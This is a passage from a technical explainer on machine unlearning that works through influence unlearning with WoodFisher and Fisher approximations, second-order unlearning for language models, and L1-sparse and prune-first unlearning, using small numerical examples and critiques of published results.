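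Δθ = (k/N) · H⁻¹ · (average gradient on the forget set − average gradient on the retain set).

Jia and colleagues reach the same result in different notation. The difference of gradients raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. The inverse Hessian makes the step longer in directions where the loss curves less.

### Forgetting one number out of four

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss for a number x is ½(θ − x)², so its gradient is θ − x and its second derivative is 1. Training gives θ = 4, and we want to unlearn the 10.

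| Number | Gradient at θ = 4 | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10 | −6 | 1/4 | 0 |

The average gradient is −6 on the forget set and 2 on the retain set, and the Hessian is 1. The update is therefore ¼ · (−6 − 2) = −2, which moves the model from 4 to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

Older versions of the formula set the forgotten share to zero and leave the others at 1/4 instead of normalising them, so the retain gradient drops out. The update is then ¼ · (−6) = −1.5, and the model ends at 2.5. It falls short because the formula still divides by four when only three numbers remain.

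At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so the normalised update is N/(N − k) times as long as the unnormalised one. This factor is 4/3 in the example and 10/9 when the forget set is a tenth of the data. A user who tunes the step length anyway would hardly notice the difference.

Jia and colleagues give a different reason for normalising. The derivation assumes that the change in the shares is small, and its error grows with the squared size of that change. They calculate the squared size as k without normalisation and k/(N(N − k)) with it, or 1 and 1/12 for the four numbers. But these figures are in different units, because each example's share is 1 in the unnormalised version and 1/N in the normalised one. Multiplying every share by the same constant doesn't change which θ minimises the loss, so the figures can be put in the same units, where they are 1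 and 4/3. The argument therefore doesn't show that normalising makes the formula more accurate. Jia and colleagues also report that normalising improved unlearning in practice, which is more consistent with the example than with their argument.

### How WoodFisher estimates the inverse

WoodFisher replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher, which requires only gradients:

F = (1/N) · Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ.

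The outer product g gᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of g. If there are fewer gradients than weights, F has no inverse, so Singh and Alistarh start from λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix. This is called damping, and they set λ to 0.00001 in their main experiments.

They then add one gradient at a time. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly from the old one:

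(A + u vᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹ u vᵀ A⁻¹) / (1 + vᵀ A⁻¹ u).

Applied to the empirical Fisher, it becomes

new F⁻¹ = F⁻¹ − (F⁻¹ g gᵀ F⁻¹) / (N + gᵀ F⁻¹ g),

starting from F⁻¹ = (1/λ) · I. For the four numbers, the matrices are single numbers and the steps are easy to follow:

| Gradient added | F | Inverse of F |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.286 |
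| −6 | 12.5 | 0.08 |

Singh and Alistarh found that they typically needed only 100 to 400 gradients, and this number replaces N in the formula. With m gradients and d weights, the amount of computation is proportional to m · d². That is far too much for a network with millions of weights, so they divide the weights into blocks and treat weights in different blocks as unrelated. With blocks of c weights, the computation falls to m · c · d. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.5 million weights, they used blocks of 1,000 or 2,000, and each pruning step took about 15 to 47 minutes. Larger blocks gave more accurate pruned networks in their tests on a small ResNet.

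"A few hundred gradients" can be misleading, because on large networks each gradient was an average over many photographs. Removing 30% of ResNet-50's weights in one step lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 55.8% when the estimate used 80 gradients from single photographs. Accuracy fell only to 75.7% when each of the 80 gradients was averaged over 100 photographs, for a total of 8,000 photographs.

Averaging also changes the size of the Fisher. If we pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 10 in the example, the average gradients are 2.5 and −2.5 and the Fisher is 6.25, half its earlier value. If we average all four gradients, the Fisher is zero. In a large data set, random batches of 100 shrink the Fisher by a factor of about 100 at the minimum of the loss, which makes the unlearning step about 100 times as long. Two users with the same formula but different batch sizes can therefore need very different step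 sizes.

### The scale problem

The empirical Fisher for the four numbers is 12.5, but the Hessian is 1. Using the Fisher in place of the Hessian gives an update of −2/12.5 = −0.16, so the model moves from 4 to 3.84 instead of to 2. The step is in the right direction but 12.5 times too small.

The Fisher and the Hessian differ here because the model doesn't describe the data well. Using squared loss amounts to assuming that the numbers have a variance of 1, but their actual variance is 12.5. If it were 1, the two would agree.

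Singh and Alistarh found a similar pattern in neural networks. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, the two matrices had much the same structure and differed mainly in scale, even though the network classified only 41.8% of test photographs correctly, so its predictions can't have matched the data closely. In a small network for handwritten digits, the matrices already looked alike early in training. Singh and Alistarh compared the matrices mainly by eye, using pictures based on 64 or 100 examples.

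Scale hardly matters for pruning. To decide which weights to remove, Singh and Alistarh give weight q the score

θ_q² / (2 · [H⁻¹]_qq),

and remove the weights with the lowest scores. If the estimated inverse is ten times too large, every score is ten times too small and the order is the same. They also adjust the remaining weights after each removal, and in that formula the inverse appears above and below the fraction line, so the error cancels.

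In influence unlearning, the update is the inverse multiplied by a gradient, so an error in the inverse's scale does not cancel. If the inverse is ten times too large, so is the step. The user therefore scales the update by a step size α, which makes the new weights θ + α · Δθ. For the four numbers, α = 12.5 gives the right answer.

A single step size α can correct the Fisher's error only if the Fisher is wrong by the same factor in every direction. Suppose a model estimates two unrelated means by squared loss, one from data with a variance of 12.5 and the other from data with a variance of 0.09. The Hessian is 1 for both. Using the Fisher instead makes the step for the first mean 12.5 times too short and the step for the second about 11 times too long, so no single α corrects both.

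Put together, one run of influence unlearning looks like this:

1. Put the network in evaluation mode, since otherwise batch normalisation makes each example's gradient depend on the rest of its batch.
2. Compute the average gradient on the forget set and on the retain set, subtract the second from the first and multiply by k/N.
3. Estimate the inverse from a sample of gradients and multiply it by the result of step 2.
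4. Try several values of α and keep the one whose scores look most like those of a retrained model.

The last step takes little compute, because every value of α uses the same update and needs only a new evaluation, but it requires an estimate of how a retrained model would score.

Jia and colleagues list the learning rates they used for fine-tuning and gradient ascent, but not the step size or number of gradients for influence unlearning. Anyone comparing a new method with this baseline has to take those two settings from the paper's code or tune them again.

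### The shortcut that stores only vectors

Influence unlearning needs only the product of the inverse with one vector, v, the difference of gradients from step 2, not the whole inverse. Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) use this to save memory in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*. They make a classifier fairer by estimating which training examples contribute most to unequal treatment of two groups and then removing those examples' influence without retraining.

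Their version of WoodFisher keeps just two vectors. One, u, starts as v and becomes the answer. The other, o, starts as the gradient of the first example. Each further gradient g then changes them by

u ← u − o · (gᵀu) / (N + gᵀo),
o ← o − o · (gᵀo) / (N + gᵀo),

where both lines use the old value of o. In the full method, o would be the current inverse multiplied by the new gradient, which requires the whole matrix. Sattigeri and colleagues instead reuse the o they already have, on the assumption that one example's gradient is close to the next one's.

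Under this assumption, the second line only multiplies o by a number, so o always points along the first example's gradient. The final u is therefore v minus a multiple of that gradient, however many gradients the user adds. In a network with millions of weights, this leaves v unchanged in every other direction, so the supposedly second-order update is little more than the plain difference of gradients.

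It can also fail in very small cases. With the four numbers in the order above, u starts at −2 and ends at 1.6, so the model moves from 4 to 5.6, away from the right answer. This happens because N + gᵀo becomes negative, which cannot happen in the full recurrence. A larger N makes this less likely.

Sattigeri and colleagues found a good match with exact influence scores, but this was after rescaling the scores to the right mean, and in networks with five units per hidden layer trained on two-dimensional points. In their fairness experiments, which used larger models, the method reduced the disparities between groups. But they used validation data to choose both a scale factor between 0.01 and 10 and the number of examples to drop, so the success doesn't show that the inverse was accurate.

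It is unclear whether this affects the usual unlearning baseline, because Jia and colleagues write that they use "the first-order WoodFisher approximation" to estimate the product but don't give a recurrence. Anyone running an existing implementation should check which version it contains.

There is a way to get the exact product from a sample of gradients without the full matrix. If the m sampled gradients are the columns of a matrix G, then

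(λI + G Gᵀ/m)⁻¹ v = (1/λ) · (v − G (mλI + GᵀG)⁻¹ Gᵀ v).

The matrix to invert now has m rows and columns. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so storing 100 gradients takes about 4.5 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The user doesn't have to split the Fisher matrix into blocks or assume that gradients are alike.

### What the update does to retained examples

When there are far more weights than gradients, WoodFisher subtracts a combination of the sampled gradients from v and divides the result by λ, as the formula above shows.

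With 400 sampled gradients and 11 million weights, the Fisher estimate contains information about at most 400 directions. In every other direction the estimated curvature is λ, so the inverse multiplies the gradient by 1/λ, or 100,000. It multiplies by much less in directions where the sampled gradients are large. The update is therefore roughly gradient ascent on the forget set, with the components along the sampled gradients removed.

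If the sample comes from the retain set, this offers some protection, because a small step at right angles to an example's gradient doesn't change that example's loss, to a first approximation. But it protects only the sampled examples and others with similar gradients.

The damping value λ also matters much more here than in pruning. Singh and Alistarh found that it made little difference to the pruned networks, and recommend a small value so that it doesn't dominate the Hessian. In unlearning, λ sets the length of most of the update, and halving it has nearly the same effect as doubling α, so the two need to be tuned together.

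### Many minima and unfinished training

The derivation assumes that the trained model is the only minimum of the loss, but neural networks have many. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives different weights but identical outputs. This symmetry is harmless here because the formula only tracks the minimum it starts from. Flat directions are a bigger problem because the weights can move along them without changing the loss, so the training data alone doesn't determine where the weights should end up.

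Damping keeps the weights near their original values. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi et al., 2026) notes that it is equivalent to a penalty on the distance from the original model. The target is therefore a network that starts at the original weights and stays close to them, whereas a retrained network starts at random weights and may end up far from the original ones.

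The derivation also requires training to have finished, so that the overall gradient is zero. The normalised formula still works fairly well when the gradient isn't zero. Suppose training on the four numbers had stopped at 5 instead of 4. The average gradient is −5 on the forget set and 3 on the retain set, so the update is again ¼ · (−5 − 3) = −2. The model moves to 3, which is one above the right answer, just as 5 was one above the original mean. The unnormalised update shrinks to −1.25. Normalising therefore does more here than lengthen the step, although the curvature of a real network changes as the weights move, so the result won't be as neat.

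### How large can the forget set be?

The formula extrapolates from the slope at the original model, so it works best for small changes. Consider a coin that came up heads 80 times and tails 20 times. A model with one weight, the logarithm of the odds, learns from these tosses by cross-entropy and predicts heads with a probability of 80%. In this case the empirical Fisher and the Hessian are both 0.16, so any error comes from the extrapolation alone. If the model forgets some of the tails, its prediction for heads becomes (in per cent):

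| Tails forgotten | Influence update | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| 10 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| 18 | 92.3 | 97.6 |
| 20 | 93.3 | 100.0 |

The influence update forgets two tosses almost perfectly. Forgetting all the tails is like class-wise forgetting, and the update still gives tails a probability of nearly 7%. In a classifier with more weights, a larger α can partly correct this error, but then α is no longer just correcting the scale of the Fisher.

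Sattigeri and colleagues also expect the approximation to get worse as they drop more examples. They got better results by dropping only the most influential examples than by dropping every example they had scored as harmful. Singh and Alistarh similarly got better accuracy in pruning by recomputing the inverse several times along the way. An unlearning run could likewise take several short steps and recompute the gradients and the inverse after each, but this would need several times as much compute.

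### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

In the four-number example, the step was too short because the Fisher was too large. When a classifier has memorised its training data, the Fisher is too small, which makes the step too long.

Take a network with two classes that gives the correct label of a training photograph a probability of p. The slope of the cross-entropy, with respect to the difference between the two class scores, has size 1 − p. The second derivative is p(1 − p). If every training label agrees with the network's preferred class, then:

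| p | Squared gradient | Second derivative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

Both approach zero as the network grows more confident, but the squared gradient shrinks much faster. Without damping, the step would be 9, 99 or 999 times too long.

The average squared gradient would equal the second derivative if the network were right as often as its confidence implies. In the row for 0.9, that means being right about nine in ten such photographs. The tenth would have a squared gradient of 0.81, so the average would be 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.81 = 0.09, the same as the second derivative. The two differ on memorised training data because the network is never wrong there, so these large gradients are missing.

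Now add the damping. If all the sampled gradients are so small that their outer products are negligible next to λ, then F is approximately λI, its inverse is approximately I/λ, and the update becomes

α · (k / (Nλ)) · (average gradient on the forget set − average gradient on the retain set).

At a minimum of the training loss, the average retain gradient points exactly opposite to the average forget gradient, so this update is gradient ascent on the forget set. If the forget set is a tenth of the data and λ is 0.00001, the learning rate is 10,000 · α. The update no longer uses any second-order information, but it still takes more computation than running gradient ascent directly.

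How close real networks get to this limit depends on how small their gradients are. The gradients may not be very small, because they also depend on the signals inside the network, which can be large, and because weight decay usually keeps the confidence below 100%. But the retrained ResNet-18 of Jia and colleagues classified 100.00% of its retained CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so this is a concern for networks of that kind.

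Small gradients distort the forget side too. Suppose the forget set has 99 photographs with p = 0.999 and one with p = 0.5. The 99 contribute slopes of 0.001 each, or 0.099 in total, and the other contributes 0.5. If their gradients point in similar directions, that one photograph supplies over 80% of the update. A photograph the network has memorised may then contribute almost nothing, even if a retrained network would get it wrong. This may partly explain why influence unlearning left the error on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 at only 2.03%, compared with 5.41% for retraining.

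### The dispute over the empirical Fisher

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig made the general objection in a 2019 paper on the limitations of the empirical Fisher. As Singh and Alistarh summarise it, the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the training errors do, while the true Fisher, which uses labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the real ones, approaches the Hessian. Kunstner and colleagues also argued that a good estimate needs many samples.

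Singh and Alistarh reply that individual gradients did not vanish in their well-trained networks, and that a few hundred samples were enough for their purposes. When they pruned each of three layers of a small ResNet, the change in training loss predicted using the Fisher was also close to the actual change.

Their reply is convincing for pruning but only partly applies to unlearning. Their ResNet-50 classified about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the network they used to compare the two matrices classified about 42% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, so many gradients were probably still large. Good pruning results are also weak evidence that the Fisher has the right scale, because pruning would have worked equally well with the wrong scale. The check on three layers is better evidence, since a Fisher with the wrong scale would have predicted the wrong loss, but it covers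 only three directions in one network.

One possible remedy is to draw the labels from the model's predictions. Singh and Alistarh tried this with one drawn label per photograph, and the pruned networks were about as accurate as before (69.3% against 69.2% with 60% of the weights removed). But when a network is very confident, the draw nearly always gives the label it already prefers. If that label has a probability of 0.999, there is only a one-in-three chance that 400 draws include a different one. The estimate is right on average, but a sample of a few hundred is likely to miss the rare labels whose gradients matter.

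Other ways of computing the inverse have their own difficulties. *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), is among the works that Sattigeri and colleagues cite when they describe existing approximations as expensive, inaccurate or unstable. One alternative uses the actual Hessian and builds up its inverse from a series,

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …,

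which works only if the curvature lies between 0 and 1 in every direction. Users therefore divide the Hessian by a scale factor larger than its greatest curvature and correct for this afterwards. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) does this for CIFAR-100 with LiSSA, a method that estimates each term from a small random batch, here ten retained examples. It sets the scale to 1,000 and adds damping to the Hessian but not to the gradient.

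With a scale of 1,000 and 1,000 terms of the series, the estimate is good where the curvature is well above 1. Where the curvature is 0.01, the correct multiplier is 100, but the series has reached only about 1. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping. The estimate avoids the vanishing gradients of the empirical Fisher, but the user still has to choose settings that determine how far the weights move in flat directions.

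### Second-order unlearning of language models

Researchers have also applied these updates to language models, which have far more weights than the image networks above. *Second-Order Information Matters* (Gu, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same recurrence as WoodFisher. It uses up to 1,024 gradients from the retain set and blocks of only 48 weights, so a model with 125 million weights fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

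Fisher Removal multiplies the WoodFisher estimate of the inverse Hessian by the gradient of a batch from the forget set, adds the result to the weights with a tuned step size, and estimates the inverse again for the next batch. The paper that proposes it reports better results than gradient ascent, but also reports that the updates are aggressive and can make the model noticeably worse after a few rounds. Fisher Forgetting, the paper's alternative, adds random noise instead, with more noise in directions where the retained data constrains the weights less. It keeps accuracy more stable over repeated rounds.

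McKinney and colleagues replace the empirical Fisher with the Gauss–Newton matrix. For each retained example, this matrix combines the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's raw output scores and the slopes of those scores with respect to the weights. For cross-entropy, it equals the true Fisher, so it doesn't depend on whether the training labels agree with the model. It still shrinks when the model is nearly certain, but more slowly than the empirical Fisher, as the two-class table shows. Language models also often have several plausible next words, which should keep the matrix further from zero.

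Their derivation starts from a different goal, which is to make the text in the forget set less likely while changing the model's answers on retained text as little as possible. If G is the Gauss–Newton matrix on the retain set, a small change δ in the weights changes those answers by a KL divergence of about ½ · δᵀGδ. For a fixed KL divergence, the direction that raises the forget loss fastest is G⁻¹ multiplied by the forget gradient. Influence unlearning uses the same direction, and they show that the approximate-retraining argument also gives it, so the same step can be used to suppress unwanted text or to imitate retraining.

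They deal with the scale problem by fixing how much each step may change the answers. If g is the forget gradient, the step is

δ = η · G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g),

and the KL divergence on retained text is then about ½η², whatever the size of g. This also makes errors in the scale of G less harmful. If G is 12.5 times too large, the step is only about 3.5 times too short, because the square root cancels part of the error. The user still has to choose η, but can do so by deciding how much change on retained text is acceptable.

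The full matrix is too large for a language model, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC, which represents the block for each layer by two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Singh and Alistarh found K-FAC less accurate than WoodFisher when they pruned a small network trained on handwritten digits. But they compared it with the empirical Fisher on a task that doesn't depend on scale, so their result doesn't settle which is better for unlearning.

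The resulting method, K-FADE, takes only a few steps. McKinney and colleagues tested it on WMDP, which measures knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and on ToFU, where a model must forget facts about invented authors. On ToFU, a single step balanced forgetting and remaining usefulness better than earlier methods did. On WMDP, K-FADE suppressed the hazardous answers while preserving general knowledge and fluency. When further training weakened the unlearning, adding the same saved update again often restored it.

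These results don't come with a guarantee. McKinney and colleagues say the error from treating the network as linear and fully trained is usually unknown. They designed the method for developers who want to suppress unwanted outputs, and say it doesn't cover the traditional case where people withdraw their data.

Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix takes less compute. *AIM* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text. It sets the damping to the average diagonal entry, so the damping changes in proportion to the Fisher, and scales the update to match ordinary fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001. These settings cap each weight's effective learning rate at about twice that value, whereas a fixed λ of 0.00001 can multiply some gradients by 100,000. But the diagonal is a crude estimate. In Singh and Alistarh's pruning tests, it did worse than removing the smallest weights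 once more than 30% of the weights were gone, and McKinney and colleagues avoid it because it ignores how weights interact.

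## Running L1-sparse unlearning: fine-tuning with a penalty on weights

L1-sparse unlearning is the easiest of the three baselines to run. It is ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set with one extra term in the loss, and it needs no frozen teacher or inverse Hessian. Jia and colleagues introduced it together with another procedure, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve sparsity, which means that many weights are zero.

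The other procedure, "prune first, then unlearn", sets most weights to zero before unlearning. A mask holds a 0 or a 1 for every weight, and the weights marked 0 stay at zero. The user can apply any unlearning method to the remaining weights.

L1-sparse unlearning fine-tunes the original, dense network without a mask. It never removes the weights that its penalty makes small. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) points out that the unlearned model is therefore no smaller than the original, despite the method's name.

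### How the penalty moves a weight

If θ_j is the j-th weight, the method minimises

(average cross-entropy on the retain set) + γ · Σ_j |θ_j|,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The forget set appears nowhere in this expression. The penalty gives the weights the steady push that plain fine-tuning lacks, and the method relies on the retained data to hold the useful weights in place.

With a learning rate of η, each training step changes a weight by

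θ_j ← θ_j − η · (slope of the retain loss + γ · sign(θ_j)).

If the retain loss doesn't depend on a weight, each step moves that weight towards zero by η · γ, whatever its size. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.0005, that is 0.000005 per step. Ten epochs over 45,000 retained photographs in batches of 256 take about 1,760 steps, so the weight moves by about 0.009 in total. Such a weight reaches zero if it starts at 0.006, but only gets to about 0.011 if it starts at 0.02.

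Ordinary weight decay instead shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. With the same coefficient and number of steps, it reduces each weight by less than 1%, so 0.006 would become 0.00595.

If the retained data does constrain the weight, the loss pushes back. Let the retain loss near the original value a be ½h(θ − a)², where h is the curvature. The two forces balance when the weight has moved by γ/h. For a few example weights, the run above gives:

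| Original value | Curvature of the retain loss | Value after 1,760 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 0.0195 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0119 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.0112 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

The first weight is safe because the loss on the retained data strongly constrains it. The second and third end up close together, although one slightly affects that loss and the other doesn't affect it at all, because the run is too short to separate them well. Even the last weight doesn't stay at exactly zero, since each step moves it slightly past zero and the next moves it back.

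In the widest layers of ResNet-18, which hold most of its weights, each neuron has 9 × 512 = 4,608 inputs. A common initialization rule gives these weights a standard deviation of √(2/4,608), or about 0.021. About a third of them therefore start within 0.009 of zero, which is within the penalty's reach. This is only a rough guide because training then changes the weights.

The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. Many optimisers add momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. A momentum of 0.9 makes the effect of a constant gradient about ten times as large, so the idle weight would move by 0.09, enough to bring nearly every idle weight in those layers to zero. Jia and colleagues list a momentum of 0.9 for training their pruned networks but give no value for unlearning, so a user who copies only their γ may be running a very different experiment.

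The number of steps matters in the same way. The instructions for the paper's code, *Unlearn Sparse*, use the same learning rate and ten epochs but forget 4,500 examples. If that is a tenth of a training set of 45,000, the run has about 1,590 steps and the idle weight moves by 0.008, which makes little difference. With 5,000 retained photographs, ten epochs would be 200 steps and the weight would move by 0.001.

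### Choosing γ and its schedule

Jia and colleagues searched for γ between 0.00001 and 0.1, weighing test accuracy against error on the forget set, and settled on a value around 0.0005. Their tuning method therefore needs the forget set, even though the training doesn't use it. An organisation that has already deleted that data would have to choose γ some other way.

The paper tests three schedules for γ. The first keeps γ constant. The second increases it over the T epochs, with γ_t = (2t/T) · γ in epoch t, so that it starts near zero and ends near 2γ. The third starts at 2γ and decays. The paper gives its formula as (2 − 2t/(2T)) · γ, which would only fall to γ and would make the penalty about 50% stronger on average than in the other two schedules. The intended formula is probably (2 − 2t/T) · γ, which mirrors the increasing schedule and falls to zero.

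For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a random tenth forgotten, the results were (in per cent, with the average gap in percentage points):

| Method | Forget error | MIA-efficacy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 6.83 | 14.97 | 96.61 | 90.13 | 2.74 |
| Constant γ | 6.60 | 14.64 | 96.51 | 87.30 | 3.33 |
| Growing γ | 3.80 | 8.75 | 97.13 | 90.63 | 3.16 |
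| Decaying γ | 5.35 | 12.71 | 97.39 | 91.26 | 1.56 |
| Retrained model | 5.41 | 13.12 | 100.00 | 94.42 | 0 |

The decaying schedule is clearly the best of the three. The other two have larger average gaps than fine-tuning without any penalty, so running this baseline with a constant γ may make it look much weaker than it is.

Jia and colleagues conclude that promoting sparsity early and then shifting the focus to accuracy on the retain set helps. That fits the decaying schedule, but it also suggests that the growing schedule, whose penalty is strongest at the end, should have the worst test accuracy. Instead, the growing schedule beat the constant one by more than three points. They give no standard deviations for either, so it's hard to tell how much of this is noise.

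After L1-sparse unlearning, the forget error of 5.35% almost exactly matches retraining, but partly because the network has become worse overall. Its test error is 8.74%. If it treated the forgotten photographs like new ones, as the retrained model does, it should get about 8.74% of them wrong too. It does better on them than on new photographs, so it has probably kept some of what it learned from them.

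In this experiment, the penalty did not raise the forget error above the 6.83% reached by plain fine-tuning. Its advantage was that it did less damage elsewhere.

The penalty helps much more clearly in class-wise forgetting. Fine-tuning without it raised the error on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to only 22.53%, while L1-sparse unlearning raised it to 100%, the same as retraining. L1-sparse unlearning had a test accuracy of 93.40%, about one point lower than fine-tuning, and both methods took about two and a half minutes. The penalty probably works better here because no retained photograph has the forgotten label, so the retain loss does little to preserve the weights that help the network predict it. In random forgetting, the retained photographs of cats preserve most of the weights that the network used to classify a forgotten cat photograph.

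Later papers often search other values of γ. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) tries 0.000001 to 0.0001, and *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* tries 0.0001 to 0.01, so the two ranges overlap only at 0.0001.

### Pruning before unlearning

For prune first, then unlearn, Jia and colleagues mostly used one-shot magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights of the original model all at once. They removed 95% of ResNet-18's weights and compared unlearning on the sparse and dense networks. For CIFAR-10, fine-tuning and influence unlearning (IU) gave the following results (in per cent, with the average gap in percentage points):

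| Task and method | Forget error, dense | Forget error, sparse | Test accuracy, dense | Test accuracy, sparse | Average gap, dense | Average gap, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class, retrained | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.83 | 91.80 | 0 | 0 |
| One class, fine-tuning | 22.53 | 73.64 | 94.31 | 94.32 | 25.78 | 11.50 |
| One class, IU | 87.82 | 99.47 | 91.42 | 90.76 | 5.41 | 1.10 |
| Random tenth, retrained | 5.41 | 6.77 | 94.42 | 93.33 | 0 | 0 |
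| Random tenth, fine-tuning | 6.83 | 5.97 | 90.13 | 90.29 | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| Random tenth, IU | 2.03 | 6.51 | 91.33 | 88.74 | 4.07 | 3.08 |

All four average gaps shrink, but each sparse network is compared with a sparse retrained network, which is less accurate than the dense retrained network. In class-wise forgetting, IU's test accuracy fell from 91.42% to 90.76%, but the difference from the retrained model's accuracy shrank from 3.41 points to 1.04 because the retrained model's accuracy fell further.

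Comparing the sparse networks with the dense retrained model instead removes this effect. The average gaps are then 11.0 for fine-tuning and 1.9 for IU on one class, and 2.0 and 3.3 on a random tenth. These gaps are still smaller than on the dense networks, so pruning did help.

After pruning, IU's forget error on a random tenth rose by 4.48 points, but its error on retained photographs also rose by 3.32 points, so most of the change was general damage. On a single class, its forget error rose by 11.65 points and its retain error by only 0.74, which looks much more like forgetting.

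The reported run times, about two and a half minutes for fine-tuning, cover only the unlearning step and leave out pruning. The settings for CIFAR-10 list 182 training epochs and "rewinding" to epoch 8, which normally means returning the surviving weights to their values at that epoch and training again from there. If a company has only a dense network when a deletion request arrives, pruning it this way would take nearly as long as retraining on the retain set. The procedure makes more sense for a company that prunes its networks anyway.

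### Why iterative pruning did not help

Iterative magnitude pruning removes a few weights at a time and retrains the network between rounds. It usually gives the most accurate sparse networks, as it did in Jia and colleagues' experiments. But after fine-tuning on the retain set, these networks forgot no better than the dense network, and their unlearning scores got worse as sparsity rose from 75% to 95%.

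They explain that every round of retraining uses the forget set, so the forgotten data strongly influences the choice of weights. One-shot pruning uses the trained weights only once, so this influence is weaker. They also tried SynFlow, which chooses the mask before training and without using any data.

SynFlow should have worked best if dependence on the forget set were all that mattered. It improved on the dense network, but one-shot pruning generally came closer to retraining. Iterative pruning may also have failed because methods that preserve accuracy well preserve it on the forget set too. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

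### The error bound for sparse networks

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for sparsity. It builds on Thudi, Deza and colleagues' analysis of a simple case, in which gradient ascent removes a single training example.

Suppose training starts from weights θ_0 and takes t steps with learning rate η. The final weights are then roughly

θ_t ≈ θ_0 − η · (sum of the examples' gradients at θ_0) + interaction terms.

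Each example contributes its own part to the sum, so adding back η times its gradient removes that part. The interaction terms arise because every step changes the weights, and so changes the gradients of later examples. Gradient ascent leaves these terms alone, and their size is the unlearning error. For a network with mask m, the bound is

error = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖ · σ(m)).

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the norm measures how far the surviving weights moved during training. σ(m) is the largest singular value of the Hessian for those weights, which measures how sharply the loss can curve. Removing weights tends to reduce both the norm and σ(m). The O means that the bound omits constant factors.

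The size of the reduction is less clear. If all weights had moved equally far, removing 95% of them would reduce the distance to about 22% (√0.05) of its former value. But magnitude pruning keeps the largest weights, which have probably moved further than most. A network that trains with few weights may also have to move each of them further. Removing weights can't increase the largest singular value of a given Hessian, but a sparse network has different weights and therefore a different Hessian.

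The proof keeps only the interaction terms with two factors of η and drops those with more. A model with one weight and the loss ½hθ² shows when this is reasonable. With η = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the terms with one, two and three factors of η are 1, 0.5 and 0.17 times the starting weight after 1,000 steps, so the later terms are shrinking. After 10,000 steps they are 10, 50 and 167 times the starting weight, although the weight has only moved to almost zero. The large terms cancel each other, so dropping some of them gives a meaningless result. For comparison, training for 182 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes over 30,000 steps.

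The printed bound also has a smaller problem, an extra factor of η. In the same model, the two-factor term is about η · (t/2) · h times the distance the weight moves, with one η where the bound has two. The proof replaces a sum of gradients with the distance moved, but that distance is η times the sum. At a learning rate of 0.1, the printed bound is therefore ten times too small. The error doesn't change the role of sparsity.

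The bound also has little bearing on the experiments above. It applies to forgetting one example by gradient ascent, whereas the experiments forget a class or a tenth of the data by fine-tuning or IU. Because it's an upper limit on the error, a smaller bound for a sparse network doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

The argument does not directly prove anything about L1-sparse unlearning, because the method has no mask. Every entry of m is 1, so the bound is the same as for any dense network. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a guarantee as a limitation, and the evidence for the penalty is experimental.

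### Do forgotten examples leave their traces in small weights?

The L1 penalty can cleanly remove the traces of the forgotten examples only if those traces are in weights that are small enough to reach zero and that the model doesn't need for the retained data.

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for the second part in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* They found that networks' memory of atypical training examples often depended on only about five neurons or channels, in various layers. They also trained networks to steer memorisation into neurons chosen in advance. Switching those neurons off reduced accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3% and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

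But even a single neuron in the widest layers of ResNet-18 has thousands of incoming weights, and some may be far too large for the penalty to remove. Researchers also disagree about where memorisation happens. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites evidence for the last layers and other evidence for neurons scattered across the network.

A weight's size is also an unreliable guide to its importance in networks with batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel's signal, so halving all the weights that feed a channel leaves its output almost unchanged. A channel with small weights can therefore matter as much as one with large weights.

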